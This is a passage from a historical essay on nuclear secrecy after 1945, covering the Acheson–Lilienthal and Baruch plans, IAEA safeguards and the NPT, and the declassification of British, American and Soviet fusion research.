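The first was to keep the secret. Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power by 1940, so secrecy might protect the United States for a few years at most. A monopoly on uranium would not help much either. Franck and his colleagues did not know how much uranium the Soviet Union had, but they thought it very unlikely that a country covering a fifth of the world's land would have no large reserves. They reasoned better than Groves, even though he had a secret survey of the world's ores and they had little information.

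The second was to win the arms race. Franck's committee accepted that American industry could produce more and better bombs than anyone else, but doubted that this would make the country safe. An enemy who feared being outnumbered might be tempted to strike first, and American cities were unusually concentrated targets. The only protection the committee could think of was to scatter the big cities' population and industry across the country.

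They therefore wanted an agreement, and thought the way the world learned of the bomb would affect the chances of getting one. A country that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it would find it hard to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. They proposed to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations.

Yet the same paper contains one of the better arguments for secrecy. Franck and his colleagues wrote that if leaders thought an agreement was unlikely, they had every reason to delay the race, which other countries would join more reluctantly if they were unsure whether a bomb would work. The committee also acknowledged that rivals might already know a good deal and that a delay might only add to their mistrust. The case for early disclosure therefore depended on a judgement about Soviet intentions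 that a group of physicists in Chicago was in no position to make.

They were more confident about timing. They wrote that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the United States' head start once it had shown that the bomb existed; the Soviet Union took four years.

### The Interim Committee and Potsdam

In early May 1945 Stimson formed the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials, to advise on the wartime use of the bomb and what should follow. He told them the bomb might prove "a Frankenstein which would eat us up" or a means of securing peace. Bush and Conant favoured free exchange of information under an international organisation. Groves estimated that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to press ahead with research and production and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable.

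The committee mostly followed Byrnes, tentatively deciding that the United States should stay ahead while seeking political agreements with Moscow. On 6 June Stimson briefed Truman on a plan under which all countries would publish their atomic work and an international committee would have full power to inspect. He admitted that the Soviets might refuse. Two weeks later, at the urging of Oppenheimer and other scientists, the committee recommended telling the Soviets that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it against Japan. It suggested that Truman might also propose later talks on making the bomb "an aid to peace".

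This was close to what Bohr had asked for, although it came a year later and only weeks before the bomb was ready. Truman did less. On 24 July, as a session of the Potsdam conference broke up, he walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin replied that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. By then Stimson was having doubts. After dealing with the Soviets at Potsdam, he wrote to the President that no control organisation could work if it had to rely on a state run through secret police.

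Truman had not used the word "atomic" or suggested any talks. He did not know that Stalin had been following the project through spies. The conversation therefore served the United States badly, because it hid nothing important from Stalin and showed him that his ally was still trying to keep the project secret. The sources used here do not record what Stalin concluded, but he can hardly have taken the conversation for candour.

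### Planning after Hiroshima

Because so few people had known about the bomb, serious planning for its control began only after August 1945. In September Stimson, who was about to retire, changed his mind again and proposed a covenant with the Soviet Union. The Soviets would not develop a bomb, while the United States and Britain would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use their own bombs. The proposal had no safeguards or penalties. When the Cabinet discussed it, several of those present thought he wanted to give Moscow the bomb. Most of them were new to the subject, and Stimson had not been clear.

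In November, Bush drafted a more workable plan. Countries would first share basic science through a United Nations agency, then accept inspection and gradually exchange information on materials and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes had come to like the idea because the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets. The version he took to Moscow in December allowed a later stage to begin before an earlier one was complete. He had also left out key passages on the stages, which an annoyed Truman made him restore. Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946.

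The United States now needed a proposal for international control. Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and the committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, chaired the group. The others were Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. They visited Los Alamos and the Manhattan Project's uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, and finished in about seven weeks.

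### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) describe how they first tried to design an inspection system, then came to think that it could not work by itself. Most of the steps towards a bomb are also steps towards a power station. An inspector at a legal uranium mine or reactor would therefore have to work out what its owner meant to do with the product.

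Inspectors would also fall behind because technology was changing quickly, and they could not look intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Good scientists would not want a job that consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith. One estimate was that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank, keep track of where scientists worked and see some industrial secrets. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

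The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, do the dangerous work. The authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate the plants that made bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical research and some power generation.

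Under this plan, any mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". Inspectors would no longer have to judge motives, because the mine itself would be the violation. The Authority's staff would also work at the forefront of the field, so they would know what a new kind of plant might look like. They would learn much of what they needed while surveying for ore or advising the operators of licensed reactors. The Authority might have to present its evidence to a body such as the International Court before entering a suspicious site to which it had no right of access.

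The plan eased the trade-off between transparency and security inside factories, but much less in open country, where the Authority's geologists would need a permanent right to return to any region as their knowledge improved. The Soviet government, which did not want any foreign missions on its territory, probably found this the hardest part to accept.

The consultants also planned for failure by having the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". If one government seized those on its territory, others could take over the ones on theirs. This gave each country a reason not to fear joining, but a collapse would leave several countries with the means to make bombs.

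### Denaturing

The consultants could leave some power generation under national control only because they relied on denaturing, which meant mixing bomb material with another isotope, a form of the same element that is chemically almost identical, so that the mixture would fuel a reactor but not make an effective bomb. The Authority would produce the fuel, denature it and lease it out. The consultants thought a government that diverted the fuel from one large power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

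The planners were more careful about denaturing than later accounts suggest. They wrote that a country could remove the denaturant with a major scientific and industrial effort, and that new discoveries might move the line between safe and dangerous. Even so, other scientists and Groves criticised the idea soon after the plan became public. Zaidi and Dafoe call it a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out, and think the planners could plausibly have foreseen this. The criticism is fairer for plutonium than for uranium. Most power reactors today run on uranium too dilute for a bomb, though a country with an enrichment plant can undo the dilution. No practical mixture of isotopes has made reactor plutonium safe in the same way.

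If denaturing failed, the Authority would have had to run nearly all nuclear power itself or accept much more inspection. Even if it worked, the consultants estimated that the dangerous plants would produce about half of the world's atomic power, because making fuel for the safe reactors would generate about as much energy as the reactors themselves.

### Releasing the secrets in stages

The plan would have ended American secrecy in four steps, which Acheson's committee described in a covering letter. Delegates at the United Nations would first receive enough theory to judge whether the plan could work. When governments established the Authority, it would receive most of the remaining science. It would receive industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants and, last, the design of the bomb when it took over research on explosives.

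The committee tried to estimate how much time the disclosure in the first step would save a country trying to build a bomb. A country that could otherwise build one in five years might save up to one year, while a slower programme would gain very little.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the plan became known, explains in its chapter on the transition why the first disclosure could not wait. Delegates would need to know enough to recognise that the Americans had withheld nothing relevant. A country that has kept a technology secret faces this problem whenever it proposes controls, because others cannot judge whether the proposed limits are in the right places. The consultants did not fully avoid the problem either, since they mentioned in their introduction that, for security reasons, they had left out some of the facts they had considered.

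The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that the United States stop making bombs at some stage, but left the timing to the American government and to negotiation. Meanwhile, the existing plants would remain on American soil, so the United States would still be ahead if the plan broke down during the transition. The prospect of keeping that lead reassured Americans but gave the Soviets little comfort.

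### What Baruch changed and Gromyko offered

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's proposal and obtained the power to alter it. He presented the revised plan to the UN commission in June 1946.

Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and proposed that no Security Council member be able to veto it. He also gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining, and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have read the survey and then withdrawn.

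Baruch inherited the order from the consultants, who had already made control of raw materials, including geological surveys, the Authority's first major task. But they had left much of the remaining schedule to negotiation, and they had wanted the United States to disclose some of its secrets before anyone signed an agreement.

On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a plan that reversed the sequence. States would ban atomic weapons at once, and the United States would destroy its stock within three months of the treaty taking effect.

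| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | International authority owns and runs them | International authority owns or manages them; private firms mine and refine | States keep them |
| Early steps | Some American theory disclosed; then control of raw materials | Survey of resources, including Soviet ones | Ban on making and using bombs |
| American bombs | Given up at a late stage, no date set | Given up at a late stage | Destroyed within three months |
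| Violations | Other states respond to clear danger signals | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each state's own laws; Security Council veto stays |

Gromyko also proposed two committees, one to exchange atomic information and one to make sure states kept the agreement. The United States could not accept the plan, because it would have had to disarm before it had a good way to know what the Soviets were doing. Historians think the Soviets did not expect the Americans to accept, and offered the plan for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

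### How the talks ended

The two sides spent much of the summer arguing over the veto, which mattered little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction was war, which no voting rule would decide. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which made it hard for him to give way.

The more serious Soviet objections were about the order of events and who would be in charge. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any controlling organisation would "in reality, probably" be American. This worry was convenient for the Soviets, but it was also reasonable, because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations at the time.

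By the middle of 1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's judgement, the American government had given up whatever hope it had of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. In October Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory but then attacked both the plan and Baruch personally. The commission adopted the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the vote had no practical effect. The following year Oppenheimer met Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor, to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks, which continued into 1949 without getting closer to agreement.

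### Groves's twenty years

American officials had negotiated believing they had plenty of time. Besides his faith in the uranium monopoly, Groves had a low opinion of Soviet industry, and in 1948 he was still comparing the two countries to an oxcart and an automobile. Other analysts assumed that the Soviets could not work on many parts of the problem at once. A rough calculation by Carl Shulman, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, casts doubt on these views by showing that the Soviet economy in 1946, even after the war's devastation, produced about fourteen times what the whole Manhattan Project had cost.

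Secrecy kept others from testing the estimate and also gave it authority, because people assumed that the man who knew the most secrets must have the best forecast. Groves used this assumption in arguments, telling opponents that they did not know what he knew. He also kept intelligence from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who formally complained. Truman did not know how few bombs the United States had, and was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947.

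But secrecy does not fully explain the mistake. Bush and Conant sat on the Interim Committee with Groves and could argue with him there. Both also signed the covering letter of March 1946, which expressed "serious doubt" that any nation apart from Britain and Canada could carry out a five-year programme. The Soviet Union tested its bomb less than three and a half years later. Either Bush and Conant had become more optimistic since 1944 or they had accepted the wording to keep the letter unanimous. Either way, they had very good access to the secrets and still signed a forecast close to Groves's. The consultants themselves had estimated that a profound change in the American position would take five to twenty years.

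The forecasting error probably reduced Washington's incentive to compromise. Baruch and his associates preferred no deal to a less favourable one because they believed that failure would leave the United States dominant for decades. But the error may also have averted a preventive strike. Some generals already favoured one, and Zaidi and Dafoe think that good evidence of Soviet progress could have made it a realistic option. It is therefore unclear whether a more accurate forecast would have made an agreement or a war more likely.

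Secrecy about the American stockpile created another difficulty. An honest early declaration would have revealed to Stalin how few bombs the United States had, when American planners were relying on them to offset his larger army. Both governments therefore had reason to fear an exchange of inventories.

### The spy scare of February 1946

In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. Groves may have been their confidential source, though some historians suspect the FBI or the Justice Department. Groves later played down the importance of the spying.

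Support for international control had been broad but vague. In October 1945, 67% of Americans in one poll wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, while only 17% wanted control through the Security Council. Many Americans also believed in a single "atomic secret" that would let anyone who learned it build a bomb. Scientists kept explaining, with little success, that the basic science was already public and that the hard part was industrial. Spies made sharing anything seem reckless to people who believed in the secret.

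The stories strengthened those who wanted the military to run atomic energy at home. Some scientists also became less willing to campaign for international control, as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate the staff at Oak Ridge.

Historians disagree about how much the espionage scare affected American policy towards Moscow. In the same few weeks, Soviet troops missed a deadline to leave Iran, Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech, and George Kennan, a diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington his "Long Telegram" arguing that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. Any of these would have hardened opinion. The American government still published the Acheson–Lilienthal plan in March and proposed a version of it in June.

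### Espionage and the 1949 test

The Soviet government already had much of the information the newspapers were worried about. Klaus Fuchs had passed on information from inside the Manhattan Project, and Stalin had decided to copy the American method of making a bomb. Wartime secrecy therefore did little to keep this information from the Soviet Union, while it left American planners, members of Congress and the public uninformed.

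Even with information from spies, the Soviet Union had to build the factories itself. In 1946 its engineers were still struggling with their first experimental reactor and with separating uranium isotopes on a large scale. These difficulties showed that the scientists who denied there was one decisive secret were right, and they also made controlling mines and plants more sensible than guarding documents.

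The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. They were lucky to find out promptly, because many officials had been so sure of the American lead that they had opposed building a system to detect Soviet tests. The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952.

### Would an earlier approach have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure was overdetermined because there were several obstacles besides secrecy. Only the United States had bombs, so any sequence of steps toward control would have left one side exposed. It was also in conflict with the Soviet Union over Europe and Iran, and many of the Americans who backed control did so only on terms that required them to give up little. A deal might have been possible if the two powers had been equally strong, or if Stalin had been content with a junior place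 in the world, but neither was close to happening.

David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, is among those who doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan. He quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. Gromyko was a Soviet diplomat at the time, although Stalin gave his diplomats little freedom and may not have confided in them. Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. This suggests the refusal was at least partly a response to American policy, and leaves a little room for the view that Stalin might have responded differently to a different policy.

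In *A World Destroyed* (1975), Martin Sherwin argued that Roosevelt knew of Bohr's alternative but chose the monopoly Churchill wanted, so nobody tested how Stalin would respond to an early approach. This claim is more modest than saying the approach would have succeeded, and the evidence that an agreement was unlikely in 1946 does not refute it. In 1944, a year before Stalin committed himself fully to the bomb, the Soviet project was much smaller, the alliance was intact and the United States had no bombs to give up.

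Roosevelt would also have given up little by trying. He could have told Stalin that the project existed, which Stalin already knew, without explaining how to build anything. The main risk, which Franck's committee had seen, was that official confirmation would make the Soviets hurry. But the reports from Stalin's spies had not yet led him to put everything into a bomb, so confirmation from Roosevelt might not have done so either.

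It is much harder to see how the talks would have ended in a treaty. Bohr had no plan for verification, and every serious plan that followed required letting foreigners search the Soviet Union for uranium. Stalin's reasons for opposing that had little to do with whether the Americans had been open with him. He also tended to treat scientific exchange as a way to extract knowledge from the other side. An approach in 1944 could have removed one source of distrust and given both governments an extra year to think. It was probably worth trying, as Sherwin argues, though Holloway is probably right that it would likely have failed.

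The Soviet objections of 1946 are some evidence that wartime secrecy had not already made international control impossible. Gromyko and *Pravda* complained about American bombs, the order of the steps and the veto, all matters of current policy. They may have had other, unpublished reasons, and historians know far less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Inspectors would also have had only a short production history to reconstruct, because in 1946 only the United States had made bomb material in quantity, and it had been doing so for about two years. After 1949 any agreement to abolish the weapons would have had to account for the output of two secret industries, and each further year of production made that harder.

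## Opening secret nuclear research: Atoms for Peace, fusion and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly, but the United States guarded its atomic secrets much as before for another four years. Between 1953 and 1958, however, it published most of what it knew about power reactors, helped to found an international inspectorate and, together with Britain, declassified its research on fusion power. Early secrecy therefore did not make later sharing and inspection impossible, and the foreclosure claim holds only in a narrower form. Governments shared much less in the 1950s than the planners of 1946 had offered, and some of what they shared helped India to make a bomb.

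### Why Washington changed course

By the end of 1953, secrecy protected much less than it had in 1946. Britain had tested a bomb in October 1952, and in August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a device powered partly by fusion. In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) told the United Nations General Assembly that any American monopoly had "ceased to exist several years ago". He expected the knowledge to eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others", and warned that even a vast lead in weapons would not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack.

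Eisenhower proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union's, contribute uranium and fissile material (which can sustain a chain reaction) from their stockpiles to an international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. He admitted that the first contributions would be small, but governments could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection. The material they contributed would also no longer be available for bombs.

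He also had less lofty reasons. In the slides *Early International Nuclear Controls*, Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, points out that the President's adviser on psychological warfare, C. D. Jackson, ran Operation Candor, the publicity effort that led to the speech. Another reason was commercial. Britain and the Soviet Union were building power reactors and would soon be able to export them, while the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred American companies from doing so.

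In August 1954, Congress replaced the 1946 law, which had blocked civilian nuclear sharing for eight years. The new law allowed the President to sign an "agreement for cooperation" with any country that promised not to use American help for weapons, and it allowed private companies to own reactors.

In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Scientists from communist and non-communist countries mixed there more freely than usual. According to a commemorative booklet by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008), the conference ended the secrecy around fission reactor technology. Its president was Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy programme.

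### How safeguards work

The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957. It never became much of a bank for nuclear material, because the nuclear powers preferred to supply their friends directly. It later set up a small emergency reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which received its first delivery in 2019. Inspection, which Eisenhower had hoped to postpone, became the agency's most important work.

IAEA safeguards are a kind of bookkeeping. A state declares its nuclear material, keeps accounts of every movement and reports them to the agency. Inspectors then visit to compare the books with what is there. They count and weigh items, take samples, and leave behind seals and cameras so that they can tell whether anyone has moved anything since. For each part of a plant they work out

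MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the amount at the last physical count, X is what has come in since, Y is what has gone out, and PE is the amount at the new count. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 880 kg. It should have 120 kg left. If the inspectors find 118.5 kg, the MUF is 1.5 kg, and they have to decide whether measurement error could explain it.

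The agency judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make a first bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. In a small plant, inspectors can detect a loss of that size from the accounts. But a large plant might separate 8 tonnes of plutonium from spent fuel in a year, and a 1% error would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore has to balance the accounts at such plants more often and rely more on cameras and seals.

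Inspectors can do all this without learning how anyone would design a bomb. But the accounts are no help if a state hides a whole plant, as Iraq did before 1991 while inspectors were regularly visiting its declared reactors. Since 1997 the agency has offered states a voluntary Additional Protocol. States that sign it report on more activities, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of key equipment, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice.

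American officials did not expect the early safeguards to be tight. In March 1957 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, said that even under the most effective controls a government might divert enough material for twenty, forty or fifty large bombs without the inspectors knowing. He thought this tolerable because other countries' arsenals would deter that government from using them. Sokolski traces this attitude to what American planners feared most, a Soviet knockout blow, which would take so many bombs that a few missing ones seemed minor. In January 1953 a panel of State Department consultants had estimated that the Soviet Union might need from 600 to 15,000 bombs to wreck the American economy beyond recovery.

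Sokolski thinks the planners were badly wrong, since scores of bombs could have destroyed the American bomber bases, and a single one in the wrong hands might have set off a larger war. Later history supports the second point more than the first, because few governments that have sought the bomb since then wanted to cripple the United States. They wanted a handful of weapons to frighten a neighbour or deter an attack, and Stassen's safeguards would have allowed them that many.

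### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The early safeguards applied only to reactors and materials that a supplier or owner had placed under them. A state could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and build another in secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970, closed this gap for most of the world.

States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the parties agreed to help one another develop it. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons because they had exploded one before 1 January 1967. They promised to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, but set no date and accepted no inspection of their arsenals.

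The five nuclear-weapon states also promised not to help anyone else get the bomb. Handing over a weapon design, which Congress had made a crime in 1946, now broke an international treaty as well. The treaty opened up civilian nuclear technology but made secrecy about weapons a duty. It wrote exclusive access into law, yet more than 180 excluded states have accepted it. Many of them did not want a bomb and feared their neighbours getting one.

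India objected that the treaty placed its limits on countries that had no nuclear weapons, and it has never joined. Israel and Pakistan have not joined either, and France and China stayed out until 1992. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Resentment of the two classes of membership has persisted at the treaty's review conferences, mostly over how little the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have done to disarm.

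### What had been lost since 1946

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a state may enrich uranium and separate plutonium for itself as long as it declares the work and lets inspectors in. Lilienthal's consultants had rejected almost exactly this arrangement in favour of an international authority that would own the dangerous plants. A state can also withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice and keep its plants.

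The larger loss was in disarmament. The earlier plan would have abolished a handful of American bombs. By 1968 the two superpowers had more than 35,000 nuclear weapons between them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty left tens of thousands in place.

The secrecy of the 1940s was probably not the main cause of this. Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever Washington disclosed, and most of the later arsenals came from an arms race that both sides could see. But secrecy probably used up some of the short period in which there was little to abolish. The consultants seem to have been too pessimistic about inspection. Many countries that could have built a bomb in the past half century have not done so. American alliances and threats were a large part of the reason, but inspections also let those countries show their neighbours that they were keeping their word.

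### India's test and the suppliers' response

India's first nuclear test is the best argument against the openness of the 1950s. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. Nobody arranged for inspections, since the IAEA did not yet exist. Indian engineers then built their own plant to separate plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, using chemistry that the United States had published. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with that plutonium. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking any promise.

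Sokolski blames the 1955 Geneva conference for spreading the know-how for producing plutonium, and ends by quoting the writer Leonard Beaton, who called the whole policy "one of the most inexplicable political fantasies in history". The criticism is partly fair, but published chemistry would have been of little use to India without a reactor to supply the spent fuel. Canada and the United States had shared the reactor technology without the inspection that was supposed to go with it, so no one could check the promise that came with the reactor.

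Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The main nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting privately in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published common rules that required safeguards on a list of sensitive exports and called for restraint in selling the means to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. From 1992 they also required most customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Developing countries complained that a group of rich countries was taking back what the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised them. In 2008, after American lobbying, the group exempted India from the 1992 rule.

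### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined whether civilian help generally leads to weapons, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Allowing for other influences such as conflict with rivals, he found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme. They were also more likely to end up with a bomb. The link was strongest for countries that faced a military threat, and it held even for help that most people regard as harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

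Fuhrmann argues that civilian help makes a bomb cheaper and makes leaders more confident that they could build one, so leaders who later feel threatened are more tempted to try. India fits this well. Its programme had civilian roots, and its interest in a bomb grew after its 1962 war with China and China's first nuclear test in 1964.

Other scholars have disputed how far the finding goes. Matthew Kroenig attributes the spread of weapons mainly to much narrower help with bomb design, enrichment or plutonium separation. If he is right, suppliers could keep selling power reactors fairly safely while withholding that help. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argues that a civilian programme adds to a country's skills but also draws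 attention to the country and gives it more to lose if suppliers cut it off.

The dataset includes many agreements but only about fifteen to thirty weapons programmes, depending on what one counts, so reclassifying a few cases could change the results substantially. Some of the causation may also run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to collect civilian agreements. Fuhrmann's study is good evidence that civilian sharing carried a real risk, but it does not show how many of the same countries would have found another route if the Americans had kept their reactors secret. Britain and the Soviet Union had reactors of their own and were the obvious alternative suppliers.

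### Three secret fusion programmes

Fusion research went from strict secrecy to almost complete openness in about two years, and as far as anyone knows, this did not spread weapons. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. To produce power this way, a machine has to heat a gas until its electrons come loose, turning it into a plasma, and then hold the plasma together at many millions of degrees. Most early designs used magnetic fields to keep the plasma off the machine's walls.

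British physicists started fusion research openly in universities after the war. Hendry and Lawson (1993), in *Fusion Research in the UK 1945*, describe how that changed in 1950. John Cockcroft, the director of the atomic research centre at Harwell, argued that a fusion machine might produce enough neutrons to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. The arrest of Klaus Fuchs, who knew all about the fusion work, had also made people nervous. In November a committee at Harwell decided to hide that Britain was trying to achieve fusion in an electrical discharge through gas.

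Peter Thonemann, whose experiments at Oxford had prompted much of the interest, objected to secrecy for any but commercial reasons. George Thomson, another pioneer of the field, reluctantly withdrew a paper he had already submitted. Two physicists at Imperial College did not want to do classified work, so they moved to other subjects and their project ended. Hendry and Lawson find the attempt at secrecy rather strange in retrospect, since the Americans already knew about the research and the Soviets must have learned of it from Fuchs. At most, Harwell could hope to hide how big the effort was becoming.

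A false report spurred both the American and Soviet fusion programmes. In March 1951 President Perón of Argentina announced that a physicist working for him had achieved controlled fusion. The claim prompted Lyman Spitzer at Princeton to invent the stellarator, a machine that confines plasma with external magnetic coils. It also sped up a Soviet proposal by Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm, which Stalin approved in May.

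*On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) states that the original purpose of fusion research in both countries was to make bomb material. Sakharov calculated that a large reactor of his design could make up to 100 grams a day of tritium, a fuel for hydrogen bombs, or 8 kg a day of uranium-233, about enough for one atomic bomb.

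Soviet secrecy was so thorough that it hindered fusion research. Even top secret reports called the plasma "goo" and its temperature "altitude". In 1952 Vitaly Shafranov joined the theory group at what became the Kurchatov Institute, but he could not read the founding reports by Sakharov and Tamm until they were declassified in 1958. One prominent theorist lost his place in the project, and then his job, for knowing someone who had emigrated.

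### Kurchatov at Harwell

None of the fusion machines worked well. In the Soviet ones the plasma stayed below about 350,000 degrees, and theorists found reasons to think it would always leak out. By the mid-1950s researchers were deeply pessimistic. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet atomic project, responded by opening the research to more people. In 1955 he organised a large but still classified conference, and in early 1956 he asked the Soviet leadership to declassify fusion research altogether. He argued that fusion power had a strictly peaceful purpose and that achieving it would take international cooperation.

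That April he travelled to Britain with Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin on the first visit by Soviet leaders to the West. He lectured at Harwell to some 300 physicists on Soviet attempts to achieve fusion by passing strong currents through gas. ITER's *60 years ago*, a history by the international fusion project in France, describes the equations, diagrams and high-speed photographs he presented, and his frank admission that many results remained unexplained. The audience learned little new physics, but they were surprised that Soviet scientists had been doing much the same work and that one of them was allowed to talk about it.

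Another account by ITER finds no satisfactory explanation of Kurchatov's motives in the archives or memoirs. It suggests that he thought no single country had the resources to develop fusion, and that he enjoyed showing how advanced Soviet science was. He may also have had less to lose than it seemed, because the lecture dealt with experiments that had disappointed his institute. The institute did not publish its other fusion papers, including those on Sakharov and Tamm's design, until two years later.

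Western governments were slow to disclose their own research in return. A week after the lecture, the Labour MP William Warbey asked in Parliament whether Britain could now publish equivalent information (Hansard, 1956). In Washington, some officials thought the lecture was a trick to get naive physicists to give away secrets. For the next two years, scientists from the three programmes met at conferences in Stockholm and Venice and gave papers that rarely mentioned fusion. They worked out who their counterparts were from the topics of their talks.

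In January 1958 Harwell announced that its large new machine, ZETA, had reached millions of degrees, and Cockcroft told reporters he was 90% certain that its neutrons came from fusion. British newspapers celebrated this as a discovery greater than Sputnik. The claim was wrong. *Derek Robinson* (Connor and Windsor, 2011) explains that instabilities in the plasma had accelerated some of the nuclei, which produced the neutrons even though the plasma as a whole was not hot enough to do so. The error embarrassed Harwell, but publication let outsiders examine the claim, and Harwell corrected it within months.

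### Declassification at Geneva

At the end of August 1958, just before the second Geneva conference on atomic energy, the American and British governments announced that they were completely declassifying their fusion programmes. The Press' *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (1958) reported the two governments' hope that this would speed up progress towards fusion power, which might still take many years. About 5,000 scientists attended the conference, and eleven countries submitted about a hundred papers on fusion. The Americans shipped in four fusion devices for their $4.5 million exhibition.

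The papers showed how much work the secret programmes had duplicated. American and Soviet scientists had separately invented the same kind of trap, which holds plasma between two regions of strong magnetic field. ITER's *Two weeks in September, 1958* recounts that Edward Teller, who had led the push for the American hydrogen bomb, said in his talk "how closely parallel" the developments had been. All three countries had also run into the same instabilities. A senior IAEA official reported to his director that industrial fusion was very far away, that the current approaches might not work at all, and that a complete exchange of information seemed the only way to go faster.

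### Measuring the Soviet tokamak

Opening fusion research did not ensure that scientists trusted each other's results. In August 1968, at a conference in Novosibirsk, Lev Artsimovich's group from the Kurchatov Institute reported that its T-3 machine had reached about 10 million degrees. T-3 was a tokamak, the ring-shaped design that had grown out of Sakharov and Tamm's proposal and that uses a current through the plasma to help confine it. No other type of machine had come close to that temperature, and many Western physicists doubted the Soviet measurements.

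Artsimovich had invited a British team to Moscow to measure the plasma temperature themselves. Culham Laboratory, which had taken over British fusion research, was good at Thomson scattering, which involves firing a laser into the plasma and collecting the small amount of light that the electrons scatter. The electrons' motion shifts the wavelength of the light, and hotter electrons spread the wavelengths more widely. The result did not depend on the Soviet instruments or the assumptions behind them.

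Derek Robinson, aged 27, arrived in October 1968, a few weeks after Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia. He could not travel more than 50 km from Moscow without permission. The rest of the team followed in the spring with five tonnes of equipment. At first they saw nothing, because light from impurities in the plasma drowned out the signal. They switched to a laser pulse that had a tenth of the energy but was about 100,000 times shorter, which left far less time for stray light to build up. The beam then made bubbles in a quartz prism, which blocked it, and they had to fix that as well.

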